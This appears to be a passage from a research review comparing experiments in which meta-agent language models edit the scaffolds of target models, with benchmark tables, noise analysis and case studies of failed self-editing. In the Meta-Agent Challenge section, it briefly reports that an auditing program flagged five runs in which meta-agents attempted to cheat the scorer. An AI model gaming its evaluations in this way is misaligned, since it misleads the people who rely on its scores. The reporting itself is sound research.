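Kim and colleagues found that answer format alone can reverse a ranking of models. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B did worse than its 8-billion-parameter relative under a scorer that required an exact match with the reference answer. Its reply "Marcy Playground was formed first", for example, was marked wrong because it was a full sentence instead of the band's name. When the researchers accepted correct answers inside longer replies, the larger model did better. A scaffold that makes the target reply with just the name can therefore produce a large gain under strict scoring but almost none when longer replies are accepted.

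### Diagnosis from execution logs

The meta-agents in *AI4AI* wrote most of their useful code after seeing the target fail. GPT-5.5's first recorded scaffold averaged 0.641 on the validation questions, and its best averaged 0.924. About two-thirds of its gain over the direct-call score came after the first attempt. GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 0.552 to 0.711 when it edited scaffolds for itself. The stronger model seems to have learned more from the same kind of evidence.

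Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) built a system around this route in *SIA*. A Meta-Agent writes a first scaffold from a description of the task, and the task-specific agent, called the target, runs in it. A Feedback-Agent then reads the scaffold's code, its scores and the complete log of the run, including every prompt, reply, tool call and extracted answer, and writes a report and a new scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 serves as both the Meta-Agent and the Feedback-Agent, and gpt-oss-120b is the target. The Feedback-Agent can also choose to train the target's weights, and it did so on each task once scaffold edits stopped helping.

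In SIA, Sonnet 4.6 makes the edits and never changes, although the title describes the system as self-improving AI. The table shows the gain from scaffold edits alone and the further gain from weight training. "Start" is the score with the Meta-Agent's first scaffold, so these gains don't include what that scaffold contributed.

| Task | Start | Scaffold edits only | With weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
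| LawBench, 191 criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| GPU program for protein modeling (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning of noisy gene-activity data (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

On LawBench, Sonnet 4.6 rebuilt the scaffold around a standard text classifier, a linear support vector machine that separates the charges using short character sequences weighted by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF). It then tuned the classifier's settings over successive versions. The method is a textbook one and the legal knowledge came from the 5,332 labeled training cases, so little of the 36.5-point gain comes from what Sonnet 4.6 knows about Chinese criminal law. Some of the gain may not depend on gpt-oss-120b either, and scoring the classifier alone would measure how much.

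After scaffold edits, the GPU program ran only 1.14 times as fast, even though Sonnet 4.6 had added a timing tool and code that parsed compiler errors and returned them to the target. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that scaffolds improve how the target searches and acts, while training gives it knowledge of the domain. Their evidence for the GPU task is weak, however, because the table above implies that weight training cut running time by 92% compared with scaffold edits alone, while *SIA-W*, a conference abstract on the same approach, reports 19%.

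The LawBench figures may also be somewhat high, because the paper describes the Feedback-Agent's logs as coming from the evaluation data. Picking the best of a few scaffolds on 913 cases would add only a few points by luck, far less than the gain.

A log of a weak agent's failures does not show how a better agent would have acted. *Skill Transfer* (2026) compares two ways of editing a skill, a written guide that an agent consults while it works. In one, the editor saw only the weak agent's failures. In the other, it also saw how a strong agent had handled the tasks. The second method did better in all eight configurations of weak agents, by up to 12 points.

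In six of the eight configurations, the weak agent scored lower with the strong agent's original skill than with no skill. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, fell from 48.0% to 39.5% on spreadsheet tasks. The skill left out steps that the strong agent took without instruction, so the weak agent had incomplete instructions. A stronger model's knowledge helps a weaker one only if it is rewritten to address the mistakes the weaker model actually makes.

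### Comparison with classical distillation

In both cases, a stronger model does expensive work once and a weaker, cheaper model benefits many times. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts both as distillation. It defines an agent as a model, its reusable artifacts such as skills and memories, and its harness. Agent distillation is any lasting transfer of a teacher's task-solving knowledge into one or more of these parts of a student agent. By this definition, GPT-5.5's scaffolds are distillation even when GPT-5.4-mini answers nothing, because the student includes the code. The scaffolds would not count under a definition that treats only the model as the student, since they transfer no knowledge into the model itself.

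The closest relative of classical distillation is the method of Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*. A teacher and a student attempt the same tasks. An analyst model compares the two logs, without access to correct answers, and notes where the student acted differently from the teacher and which shared habits to keep. A second step merges the notes into a skill document for the student. The researchers measure the result as a share of the gap:

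share closed = (student with skill − student) / (teacher − student)

On spreadsheet tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 28.0 alone and 71.7 with the skill, while its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 79.3. The skill closed 85% of the gap on these tasks, and between 75% and 95% across three benchmarks. It beat one round of training on the teacher's outputs and was competitive with several rounds. Running the weaker model with the skill also cost less than running the teacher, which was 8.3 times as expensive per spreadsheet task in one pairing.

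On two of the three benchmarks, however, Yuan and colleagues had given the teacher its own skill document to make it clearly better than the student. Part of the gap the student closed was therefore due to that document, which the analyst reconstructed from the teacher's behavior. Text can evidently convey procedures well, but this result doesn't show that it can convey everything a stronger model knows.

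Unlike classical distillation, a scaffold works with models whose weights the user can't access, and people can read and correct it, but the gain lasts only while the scaffold is in place. The gain is also usually limited to tasks close to the original. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* moved scaffolds for repairing software between programming languages. They helped in 18 of 20 language pairs but did worse than a scaffold evolved for the new language in 14. General habits in a scaffold can therefore help with a similar task, but a rule specific to BigToM stories is of no use elsewhere.

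### The rival reading: ability the target already had

The gain may come from eliciting abilities the weaker model already has rather than from transferring knowledge to it. Qian and colleagues partly adopt this reading when they explain the headroom pattern as the recovery of latent competence.

In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, the same model edited the scaffold and ran in it, so the gains did not come from a stronger model. Most of the repaired failures were careless steps, such as submitting code that did not compile or editing a test file that the hidden tests would later replace. GPT-5-mini made few such mistakes and gained almost nothing in any language.

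Kim and colleagues test the reading directly by running each task many times. If a target solves a task c times in n runs, the chance that k of those runs, drawn at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The average over all tasks is called pass@k. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. With a large k it approaches the share of tasks that the target can solve at all. A scaffold that only makes the target more reliable raises the first number and leaves the second roughly where it was.

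On LawBench, GPT-OSS-20B in its new scaffold beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the plain one by 16 points with one attempt. The lead disappeared by 11 attempts, and at 64 the larger model had solved 60% of the cases to the smaller model's 56%. On the hard questions of HotpotQA, the optimized scaffolds raised Qwen3-8B's coverage at 128 attempts from 70.7% to at most 73.2%, or one more question out of 41. Qwen3-32B reached 78.0% in the original scaffold. A further search focused on hard questions made success more frequent but did not increase the number solved. In these cases Opus 5, a far stronger meta-agent, mostly made its target more reliable.

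AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated phone apps, is an exception. The new scaffolds raised coverage of its hard tasks from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. An agent that acts in an environment can obtain information it would otherwise never see, so a better procedure can let it solve new tasks.

Three observations would help to tell the explanations apart.

| Observation | Ability drawn out | Ability transferred | Target bypassed |
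|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts without the scaffold | target solves most of the tasks at least sometimes | target almost never solves them | uninformative |
| Target writes its own scaffold | most of the gain remains | much of the gain disappears | depends on how hard the code is to write |
| A much weaker model replaces the target | score falls | score falls, unless the scaffold supplies everything | score barely moves |

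The test with many attempts doesn't work on two-option questions, because five random guesses include a correct one 97% of the time. For these questions, researchers would have to check whether the target's success rate on each one is reliably above one half.

The *AI4AI* results fit different columns on different benchmarks. The BigToM results belong mostly in the last column. The results on Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs, better support transfer, since GPT-5.4-mini gained only 0.080 from its own scaffolds and a further 0.154 from GPT-5.5's, although code answered many of those questions too. A stronger meta-agent made a large difference here, but in some other experiments its strength barely mattered.

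On MuMA-ToM, it took a stronger model to find the prompts that brought out the target's ability, though GPT-5.4-mini, the target, already had much of the ability it needed. A GPT-5.5 scaffold scored 0.928 almost entirely by code, but one of Sonnet 4.6's scaffolds scored 0.950 while code answered only 46% of all questions in the four benchmarks. If code handled all of BigToM, as that run's perfect score there suggests, GPT-5.4-mini must have answered at least 300 or so of the 900 MuMA-ToM questions itself and got most of them right. The six scaffolds it designed for itself averaged only 0.474, hardly better than no scaffold.

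## Reruns that change the meta-agent and keep the target

*AI4AI* is one of several experiments from 2026 that swap the model that edits the scaffold and keep the model that runs in it. When the target t stays the same, F0(t) and F(t, t) stay the same too. For any two meta-agents m₁ and m₂,

[F(m₁, t) − F(t, t)] − [F(m₂, t) − F(t, t)] = F(m₁, t) − F(m₂, t)

The left side is the difference between two helper parts, and the right side needs only two ordinary scores, so researchers can measure how much a stronger editor adds without letting the target edit its own scaffold.

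Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini's score depended heavily on which model wrote its scaffold. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, published in May 2026 by researchers from Amazon and five universities, found almost no such dependence. Edits by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, helped about as much as edits by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Seven meta-agents and three targets

The experiment used three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and the target must write a patch that passes hidden tests. MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that each take three to six calls to outside tools, such as calendars and databases. SkillsBench has 86 tasks in 11 fields, from data analysis to audio production.

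The target works through the tasks in batches. After each batch, the meta-agent receives the full record of what the target did, along with its outputs and scores and the grader's feedback. The meta-agent then edits the scaffold, and the target uses the edited version for the next batch.

On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, the meta-agent may edit only the written skills that the target can load. On MCP-Atlas, it may also edit the system prompt and add notes to a memory file. It may not change the tools on any of the three benchmarks. Its standing instructions are to make concise, reusable updates and to prefer small edits to broad rewrites. All pairings on a benchmark share the same starting scaffold, tasks, instructions and budget, though the researchers do not state how many rounds the budget allows.

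Each task counts once, and its score comes from the scaffold before the meta-agent saw that task. This prevents a meta-agent from getting credit for a task it has already studied. It also shrinks the measured differences between meta-agents, because the early tasks run in a scaffold that has barely changed. Suppose one meta-agent's edits raise the score by 10 points by the end of the stream and another's raise it by 4, with both gains growing steadily from zero. The average gains over the stream will be 5 and 2, so the reported gap will be half the gap between the final scaffolds.

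The table shows how many percentage points each meta-agent added to the pass rate, averaged over three targets: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The last column is the plain average of the other three.

| Meta-agent | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
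| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

On every benchmark, the best and worst meta-agents are within 3.1 points of each other, and their ranking changes from one benchmark to the next. Qwen3-235B, for example, was the best meta-agent on SWE-bench Verified and the worst on MCP-Atlas.

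The spread is wider for a single target. The paper's figure of at most 5.1 points applies only to MCP-Atlas, where Qwen3-235B scored 24.2% with Haiku 4.5's edits and 29.3% with Opus 4.6's. The largest spread on SWE-bench Verified is 5.0 points, also for Qwen3-235B. The largest on SkillsBench is 9.3 points, for Sonnet 4.6, which scored between 22.1% and 31.4% depending on which model made the edits.

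All three targets also served as their own meta-agents, so the helper part can be calculated by subtracting the score with the target's own edits from the score with the stronger meta-agent's edits. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B rose from 20.7% to 40.0% with its own edits and to 38.0% with Opus 4.6's, so the helper part is −2.0 points. On MCP-Atlas, it fell from 25.0% to 24.3% with its own edits and rose to 29.3% with Opus 4.6's. The helper part there is 5.0 points, which is more than the 4.3-point gain from Opus 4.6's edits.

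To explain the similar averages, the researchers compared two skills written for one SkillsBench task, which asks for a program that counts jobs in an event log. Without a skill, Opus 4.6 did not filter for the events that mark a finished job and scored 0.67. With a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus 4.6, it scored 1.0. The two skills contained the same five steps. But over all 86 tasks, edits by Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, helped Opus 4.6 less than any other meta-agent's did, adding only one solved task.

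### Could noise hide a difference?

Each pairing has one published score, without error bars. The number of tasks gives a rough upper limit on the noise from individual passes and failures. If every attempt were an independent draw at the target's average pass rate, each gain in the table would have a standard error of about 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, and about 2.4 points on SkillsBench. The highest and lowest gains from seven equally good meta-agents would then differ by about 3 points on the two larger benchmarks and 6.5 on SkillsBench, and the observed spreads are no larger.

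The real noise is probably smaller, because a target solves some tasks every time and others never. Still, each SkillsBench score rests on little evidence. Every score in the matrix corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 86, so each seems to come from one verdict per task, although the paper describes five trials. The 9.3-point spread for Sonnet 4.6 is a difference of eight tasks.

Noise could therefore hide a modest advantage. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Opus 4.6 leads Qwen3.5-9B by about 0.6 points, with a standard error of up to 1.4. These data are consistent with a true lead of 3 points, which would be large next to a typical gain of 4, but not with a gap like the 31 points between the best and worst editors in *AI4AI*. The standard error doesn't include variation in the editing itself, and the same meta-agent might write a good skill on one run and a useless one on the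 next.

One difference seems too large for chance. In the second half of the study, three of the meta-agents edited scaffolds for six targets. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6's edits raised the targets' pass rates by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for Qwen3-235B's, and Opus 4.6 was the better editor for all six targets. The standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points under the same pessimistic assumption. This comparison is an extreme case, because Qwen3-235B was the worst editor on this benchmark. Even so, "flat" describes the MCP-Atlas results less well than those on SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen3-235B's edits did slightly better than Opus 4.6's.

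### Which targets can use a better scaffold

Results differ greatly among the same six targets. The table gives each target's pass rate before any edits and its gain from the most helpful of the three meta-agents, a selection that slightly inflates the gains. The last two columns come from SkillsBench. The load rate is the share of runs in which the target opened at least one skill. The follow rate is the share of those runs in which the target did what the skill required. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged this without knowing which model had produced each run.

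| Target | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench | Load rate | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6, +4.4 | 3.6, +1.0 | 0.0, +5.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7, +19.3 | 25.0, +4.3 | 4.7, +1.1 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2, +15.8 | 28.0, +7.0 | 0.0, +7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0, +2.4 | 42.4, +3.6 | 5.8, +15.1 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2, +2.8 | 54.0, +3.2 | 24.4, +3.5 | 96% | 73% |
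| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2, +2.6 | 61.0, +3.6 | 25.6, +5.8 | 96% | 76% |

On SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, the mid-range models gained most. The strong models had less room to improve, and the weakest, Qwen3-32B, gained little despite having the most room. SkillsBench fits this pattern poorly, because four of the six targets started below 6% and their gains ranged from 1.1 to 15.1 points.

Qwen3-32B often failed to use the guidance. In one run it picked out the right skill but put the command to load it inside a longer message, and the software rejected the message as malformed. In another it loaded a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook, which listed several methods to try in turn. When the first method failed, Qwen3-32B declared the task complete without trying the others. Its adherence to a loaded skill, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end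 of the run. Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

Written advice from a skilled editor can't do much for a target like this. The researchers recommend that developers spend money on a better target rather than a better meta-agent, because even with its best editor, Qwen3-235B scored 18.6 to 35.2 points below Opus 4.6 with its worst. The recommendation is good for someone choosing which models to buy, but it is based on final scores rather than gains, and most of the gap was there before any editing.

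*EVO-HARNESS* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller test on the 300 bug reports of SWE-bench Lite. Each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the tasks once with its own edits and once with the other's. Opus 4.7 rose from 70.7% to 75.3% with its own edits and to 76.0% with Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 58.0% to 55.3% with its own edits and to 55.7% with Opus 4.7's. Changing the editor changed each model's score by one or two tasks out of 300. However, the target drafts each lesson after a failed task and the editor merges the drafts into the skills, so the target still did part of the editing when the editor changed.

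### Building a whole agent against a deadline

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their meta-agents a much harder job in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*. A coding agent gets an isolated computer, access to the target model and a tool that scores its work on development tasks. It has 12 or 24 hours to write a complete agent, starting from only a short specification of the interface its program must support. The scoring tool reports which tasks the program got right and its overall accuracy, but not the correct answers. After the deadline, the program runs on hidden test tasks.

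Lu and colleagues kept the target fixed within each of five domains, using Qwen3-8B for mathematics, science and competitive programming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for software repair and command-line work. Differences within a domain therefore come from the meta-agent or its coding tool, since the GPT and Gemini models ran in different tools from the Claude and open-weight models. Neither target served as its own meta-agent, so these results can't show how much of the gain is available without a different model as meta-agent. The table shows the best and worst average over three runs, in percent.

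| Domain | Target | Human baseline | Best meta-agent | Worst meta-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3-8B | 73.3 | Sonnet 4.6, 78.3 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 21.7 |
| Science (GPQA/HLE) | Qwen3-8B | 59.7 | Opus 4.6, 57.2 | Kimi-K2.5, 25.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | Opus 4.6, 55.7 | Kimi-K2.5, 2.7 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench) | Haiku 4.5 | 63.7 | Opus 4.7, 60.9 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.4 |
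| Command line (Terminal-Bench) | Haiku 4.5 | 32.6 | Opus 4.7, 39.3 | MiniMax-M2.7, 4.5 |

Only 5 of the 39 combinations of meta-agent and domain beat the human baseline. Claude models produced four of them, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the fifth, on Terminal-Bench. Three of the five margins are smaller than 2 points. The clearest win is Opus 4.7's on Terminal-Bench, where all three of its runs beat the baseline average.

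The baseline is harder to beat in some domains than in others. For software repair and command-line work, it is an established framework built by engineers. In the other three domains, it appears to be a minimal agent with a standard prompt, which Lu and colleagues describe as the lower bound for a simple program. In mathematics, five of the seven meta-agents therefore spent up to 12 hours building agents that did worse than prompting Qwen3-8B directly.

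General ability doesn't predict the ranking well. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 built an agent that averaged 18.3%, behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 34.5%. The results also vary widely between runs. Sonnet 4.6's three science agents scored 56.5%, 58.5% and 0%. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 10 points, while the standard deviation of the human baselines never exceeded 5.3. The bottom of the ranking is still far below the top, but three runs are too few to order models with similar scores.

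Many of the worst results came from ordinary engineering failures. Some agents held all their answers in memory until the end and submitted nothing when time ran out. Some meta-agents settled on a poor design early and spent the remaining hours fixing small bugs in it. The best agents were simple. In mathematics and science, they asked the target several times and took a vote. In software repair, they used a short loop with a few tools and one reminder to check the work. Lu and colleagues' auditing program also flagged five runs for attempted cheating, but none of the attempts raised a score because the test server was isolated.

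### Comparisons between strong meta-agents

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Scale AI, tests an intermediate case in which the meta-agent can edit all of the target agent's code but starts from a working agent and can undo a bad change. The target, GPT-4.1 mini throughout, averaged 50% over five benchmarks before any edits. It averaged 59% after edits by Claude Opus 4.5, 57% after edits by Sonnet 4.5 and 52% after edits by GPT-5.2-Codex. Each figure averages three runs per benchmark.

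The differences between these editors came almost entirely from tasks that depend on tools. On customer service tasks for a simulated shop, GPT-4.1 mini rose from 38% to 55% with Opus 4.5's edits but only to 40% with GPT-5.2-Codex's. On mathematics, none of the three editors changed its score by more than a point, and on science questions GPT-5.2-Codex was the best of the three. *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents* (Siegel, 2026), the company's own summary, concludes that optimizers improve how an agent interacts with the world but not how it thinks.

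The software around the meta-agent mattered about as much as the choice of model. The target averaged 53% when Sonnet 4.5 edited it in plain Claude Code and 61% when Sonnet 4.5 used VeRO's own editing agent. That difference is 8 points, compared with 7 between the best and worst models.

*Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues at Airbnb, 2026) also varied the editor while keeping GPT-5.4-mini as the target. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the best average, best-case and worst-case gains on BFCL, a test of multi-step tool calls. On τ²-Retail, another simulated shop, Sonnet 4.6 gave the largest average gain and GPT-5.5 gave the most dependable one. Some cheaper models also did well. Noise is a serious problem on τ²-Retail, which has only 74 test tasks. With the editor and the target both fixed, one simple search method's results ranged from an average loss of 13.5 points in its worst setting to a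 gain of 23.0 in its best run.

*Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) tests five strong meta-agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on the same target, Qwen3.5-Plus. A new search method beat the usual one with all five, though by different amounts. This supports the method, but because all five meta-agents are strong, it doesn't show what happens with a weak one.

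### Why the results disagree

The table sets the flat results beside the steep ones. All scores are in percent, and each row keeps one target.

| Experiment | Target | What the meta-agent could write | Score without a search | Scores across meta-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | Sonnet 4.5 | Skills | 58.0 | 55.3 to 55.7 |
| *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-235B | Skills | 20.7 | 35.0 to 40.0 |
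| Ursekar and colleagues, five benchmarks | GPT-4.1 mini | All code, from a working agent | 50 | 52 to 59 |
| Qian and colleagues, four benchmarks | GPT-5.4-mini | A whole program | 48.8 | 56.3 to 87.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | Haiku 4.5 | A whole program | 32.6, with a human-built agent | 4.5 to 39.3 |

The scores spread out as the meta-agent's job grows, so the size of the job is the most likely explanation. A skill is about a page of text, and a weak model can write a decent one after reading the grader's feedback. If the skill is bad, the target still has its working tools and can ignore the advice. When a meta-agent writes the whole program, one bug can make it fail completely, but the meta-agent also has more ways to improve the score. MCP-Atlas fits this explanation because it allowed the widest edits in its experiment and showed the clearest advantage for Opus 4.6.

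Researchers have tested only half of this explanation. In *Beyond Prompts*, the search could edit only prompts or also add code that checks tool calls before they run. With the code, the average gain rose from 5.8 to 14.2 points on BFCL and from 1.8 to 14.9 on τ²-Retail. When the search could change the agent's execution code without restriction, the gains fell to 6.5 and 4.7. The kind of edit therefore affects the size of the gain. But *Beyond Prompts* did not compare strong and weak editors under each set of permissions, so the claim that wider permissions make the choice of editor matter more is still a conjecture.

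Meta-agents don't always make large changes when they are allowed to. Siegel reports that over half of all changes in VeRO were prompt edits, even when the meta-agent could change tools and control flow. This may be one reason VeRO's three editors ended up fairly close together.

A related conjecture is that much of the difference between a good skill and a mediocre one may be lost when the target ignores instructions. Written advice works only if the target follows it, whereas code runs regardless, and Qwen3-235B follows a skill in only 35% of the runs that load one. No experiment has given the same target the same lesson as text and as code, from both a weak and a strong editor.

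Limited room for improvement only partly explains why the choice of editor made little difference. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gained at most 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified from any editor, so the editors had little chance to differ. This agrees with the failed search on a strong target in *Task-CoEvolve*. But Qwen3-235B, which started at 20.7% and had plenty of room to improve, gained between 14.3 and 19.3 points from each of the seven editors, including the one with 9 billion parameters.

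Ursekar and colleagues tested headroom another way, by giving their optimizer a simple and an elaborate version of an agent. On GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, the simple version gained up to 11.5 points and the elaborate one up to 6.9. A crude starting scaffold therefore leaves more to gain, but this test doesn't show whether such a scaffold also favors a stronger editor.

Existing results give little support to the idea that strong meta-agents win where code can solve the task. In *AI4AI*, code answered nearly all of the BigToM questions but only about a third of those in MuMA-ToM, yet GPT-5.5's scaffolds had a far larger lead over the target's own scaffolds on MuMA-ToM. The meta-agent's skill seems to matter when the code is hard to get right, not simply when code can solve the task. The Meta-Agent Challenge also shows wide gaps in software repair, where a fixed program can't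 replace the model that reads each bug report.

The quality of the feedback may matter too. Yang and colleagues concluded from building their own optimizer that diagnosis is the bottleneck in scaffold search, and that this also applies to the choice of meta-agent. If so, detailed feedback could help a weak editor catch up by supplying part of the diagnosis. The editors in the flat experiment received full records with the grader's comments, while those in the Meta-Agent Challenge received only right-or-wrong marks and an overall score.

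Wei and colleagues varied the feedback but kept Opus 4.6 as both editor and target. When the model had to judge its own work without outside feedback, it scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Lite, down from 63.7% with no edits. A pass or fail signal alone raised the score to 67.3%, and detailed feedback raised it to 67.0%. On CL-Bench, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the model scored 34.0% with detailed feedback and 29.9% with pass or fail alone. Outside feedback therefore helps even a strong editor, but nobody has tested whether it narrows the gap between a strong editor and a weak one.

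The number of rounds has the least evidence behind it. In VeRO, raising the budget from 2 evaluations to 32 left the scores on science and mathematics flat, but the search had hardly worked on those tasks anyway. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the number of evaluation calls was a weak predictor of the final score, while longer total working time and longer pauses between calls went with better results. These correlations are across different models, so they may only reflect that better meta-agents work more patiently. A gap between editors could still widen over many rounds, as small advantages add up. Testing this would take a strong and a weak editor working on the same target for the same number of rounds, with every intermediate scaffold scored on tasks neither editor has seen.

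## Improvement when no stronger model helps

Replacing the meta-agent with a stronger model shows how much the stronger model adds. To measure the rest of the gain, F(t, t) − F0(t), the target must edit its own scaffold without help from another model. Xu ran this experiment with four models. Two gained about 5 points, one gained less than 2, and one lost 9.

### Four models that edit their own scaffolds

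The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, plus a weaker model from each family, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each started from the 49-line scaffold and went through five rounds. In every round the model attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.1 has command-line tasks.
- GAIA2 asks the agent to handle requests in simulated phone apps.
- OfficeQA Pro requires calculations from old US Treasury bulletins.
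- τ³-Bench banking consists of conversations with a simulated bank customer.
- SWE-Bench Pro asks for repairs to large code repositories.

A fresh session of the same model, running in the same scaffold, then read the full records of all 60 attempts, including scores and grader output, and edited the code. It also updated a notebook that stayed with the scaffold from round to round.

Xu capped the number of new lines at 500 in the first round and lowered the cap to 100 by the last. Each new version also had to complete a trial run with a mock model. The program never checked whether the new version scored higher than the old one, so a harmful edit could be kept.

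The table gives average success rates on held-out tasks, in percent. The human-built scaffold is Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models.

| Model | Seed scaffold | Its own evolved scaffold | Gain (95% interval) | Human-built scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 59.01 | 5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mean of three searches | 55.69 | 60.64 | 4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.56 |
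| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 55.12 | 1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 37.24 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.77 |

No other model took part, so the same-model part of the gain is clearly positive for GLM-5.3 and Sol. It is also modest, since both models ended up matching the scaffolds that engineers had built, largely by adding features engineers already use. Within the first two rounds, all four models added limits on output length, time limits for commands, and code to shorten long histories.

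Sol's gain came almost entirely from attempts that had crashed or timed out in the seed scaffold. Attempts that had ended with a wrong answer contributed a net −0.07 points. GLM-5.3, however, gained 3.29 of its 5.26 points from wrong answers that became right.

Xu also tested Sol's scaffold on five benchmarks that the search had never used. The average gain was 12.47 points, but about 90% of it came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, which consists of research questions about a collection of about 100,000 web pages. A broad text search of that collection can print tens of millions of characters. The seed scaffold passed all of them to the model, exceeded the input limit and aborted. Truncating the output raised Sol's score from 34 to 90. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1.58 points, which is within the noise.

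In both families, the stronger model gained more from editing its own scaffold. The GLM result is weak evidence that editing requires a capable model, because the 3.3-point difference is well within the noise and each GLM model had only one search. Luna's loss is stronger evidence.

### How GPT-5.6 Luna made its own scaffold worse

Luna's score fell through a chain of edits, each of which looked reasonable in the light of the records from the round before.

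1. In round 1, Luna added code to shorten the conversation history when it neared the input limit. This step is called compaction. The code was certain to keep only the system prompt and the task description, and it could delete everything else.
2. On GAIA2 and the banking tasks, the user's requests reach the model as the output of a tool, so the code treated them as ordinary history and deleted them. In 89 of 100 held-out GAIA2 runs, Luna saw the user's request and later lost it.
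3. Without the information it needed, the model inspected its environment again and again, and the runs grew longer.
4. As editor, Luna took the longer runs to mean that the model was repeating useless attempts. Over the next three rounds it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000.
5. The lower limit deleted even more. By the end, 30.6% of held-out runs timed out, compared with 5.6% in the seed scaffold.

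Scores fell from 43 to 28 on GAIA2, from 28 to 12 on the banking tasks and from 51 to 34 on SWE-Bench Pro.

The mistake is easy to make from logs alone, because a model repeats itself both when it has lost its instructions and when it is stuck. Restoring the old limit and comparing scores would have been a simple test. The search by Tian and colleagues made this kind of comparison for every edit, and its rules would probably have rejected Luna's cuts.

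Luna's editing may also have suffered, since the editor runs in the scaffold it is editing. Luna's five editing sessions processed 2.5 million input tokens in total, while the sessions in each Sol search processed at least 6.9 million. The difference could mean that Luna's history kept disappearing, or only that Luna read the records less thoroughly.

Luna scored 8.30 points above the seed in Codex, so it could use a good scaffold. Its failure was therefore in editing. The STOP reruns could not establish the same for GPT-3.5.

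Sol, the stronger model, also wrote compaction code that deleted the bank customer's request. Of the 11 held-out banking runs in which the code took effect, only one succeeded. Sol didn't keep tightening the limit, so the damage stayed small.

Luna did better in exploratory runs where Xu had it edit a scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2.1 alone, at a higher reasoning effort. The held-out score rose from 51.7 to 62.1 in three of the four runs, and to 52.9 in the fourth, which made only one large update. These are single searches on 29 held-out tasks, but they suggest that Luna had trouble because it had to work out the causes of failures across five kinds of task at once, with no test to catch a wrong guess.

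### GLM-5.3-Flash and a fault in plain view

In the first stage, GLM-5.3-Flash's edits cut crashes from 7.1% of runs to 1.4%, but many of the runs that no longer crashed ended with wrong answers. A defect in its code also added an extra copy of every tool result to the history.

Xu then gave GLM-5.3-Flash and Sol two more rounds on a new benchmark, Claw-Eval, which includes tasks with images and video. GLM-5.3-Flash's scaffold had no way to view images. In one task, the model had to find the part of a video in which two boys chase each other, and it tried to locate it from numerical differences between frames until its ten minutes ran out. In the first batch of training tasks, nearly every one of this kind hit the time limit.

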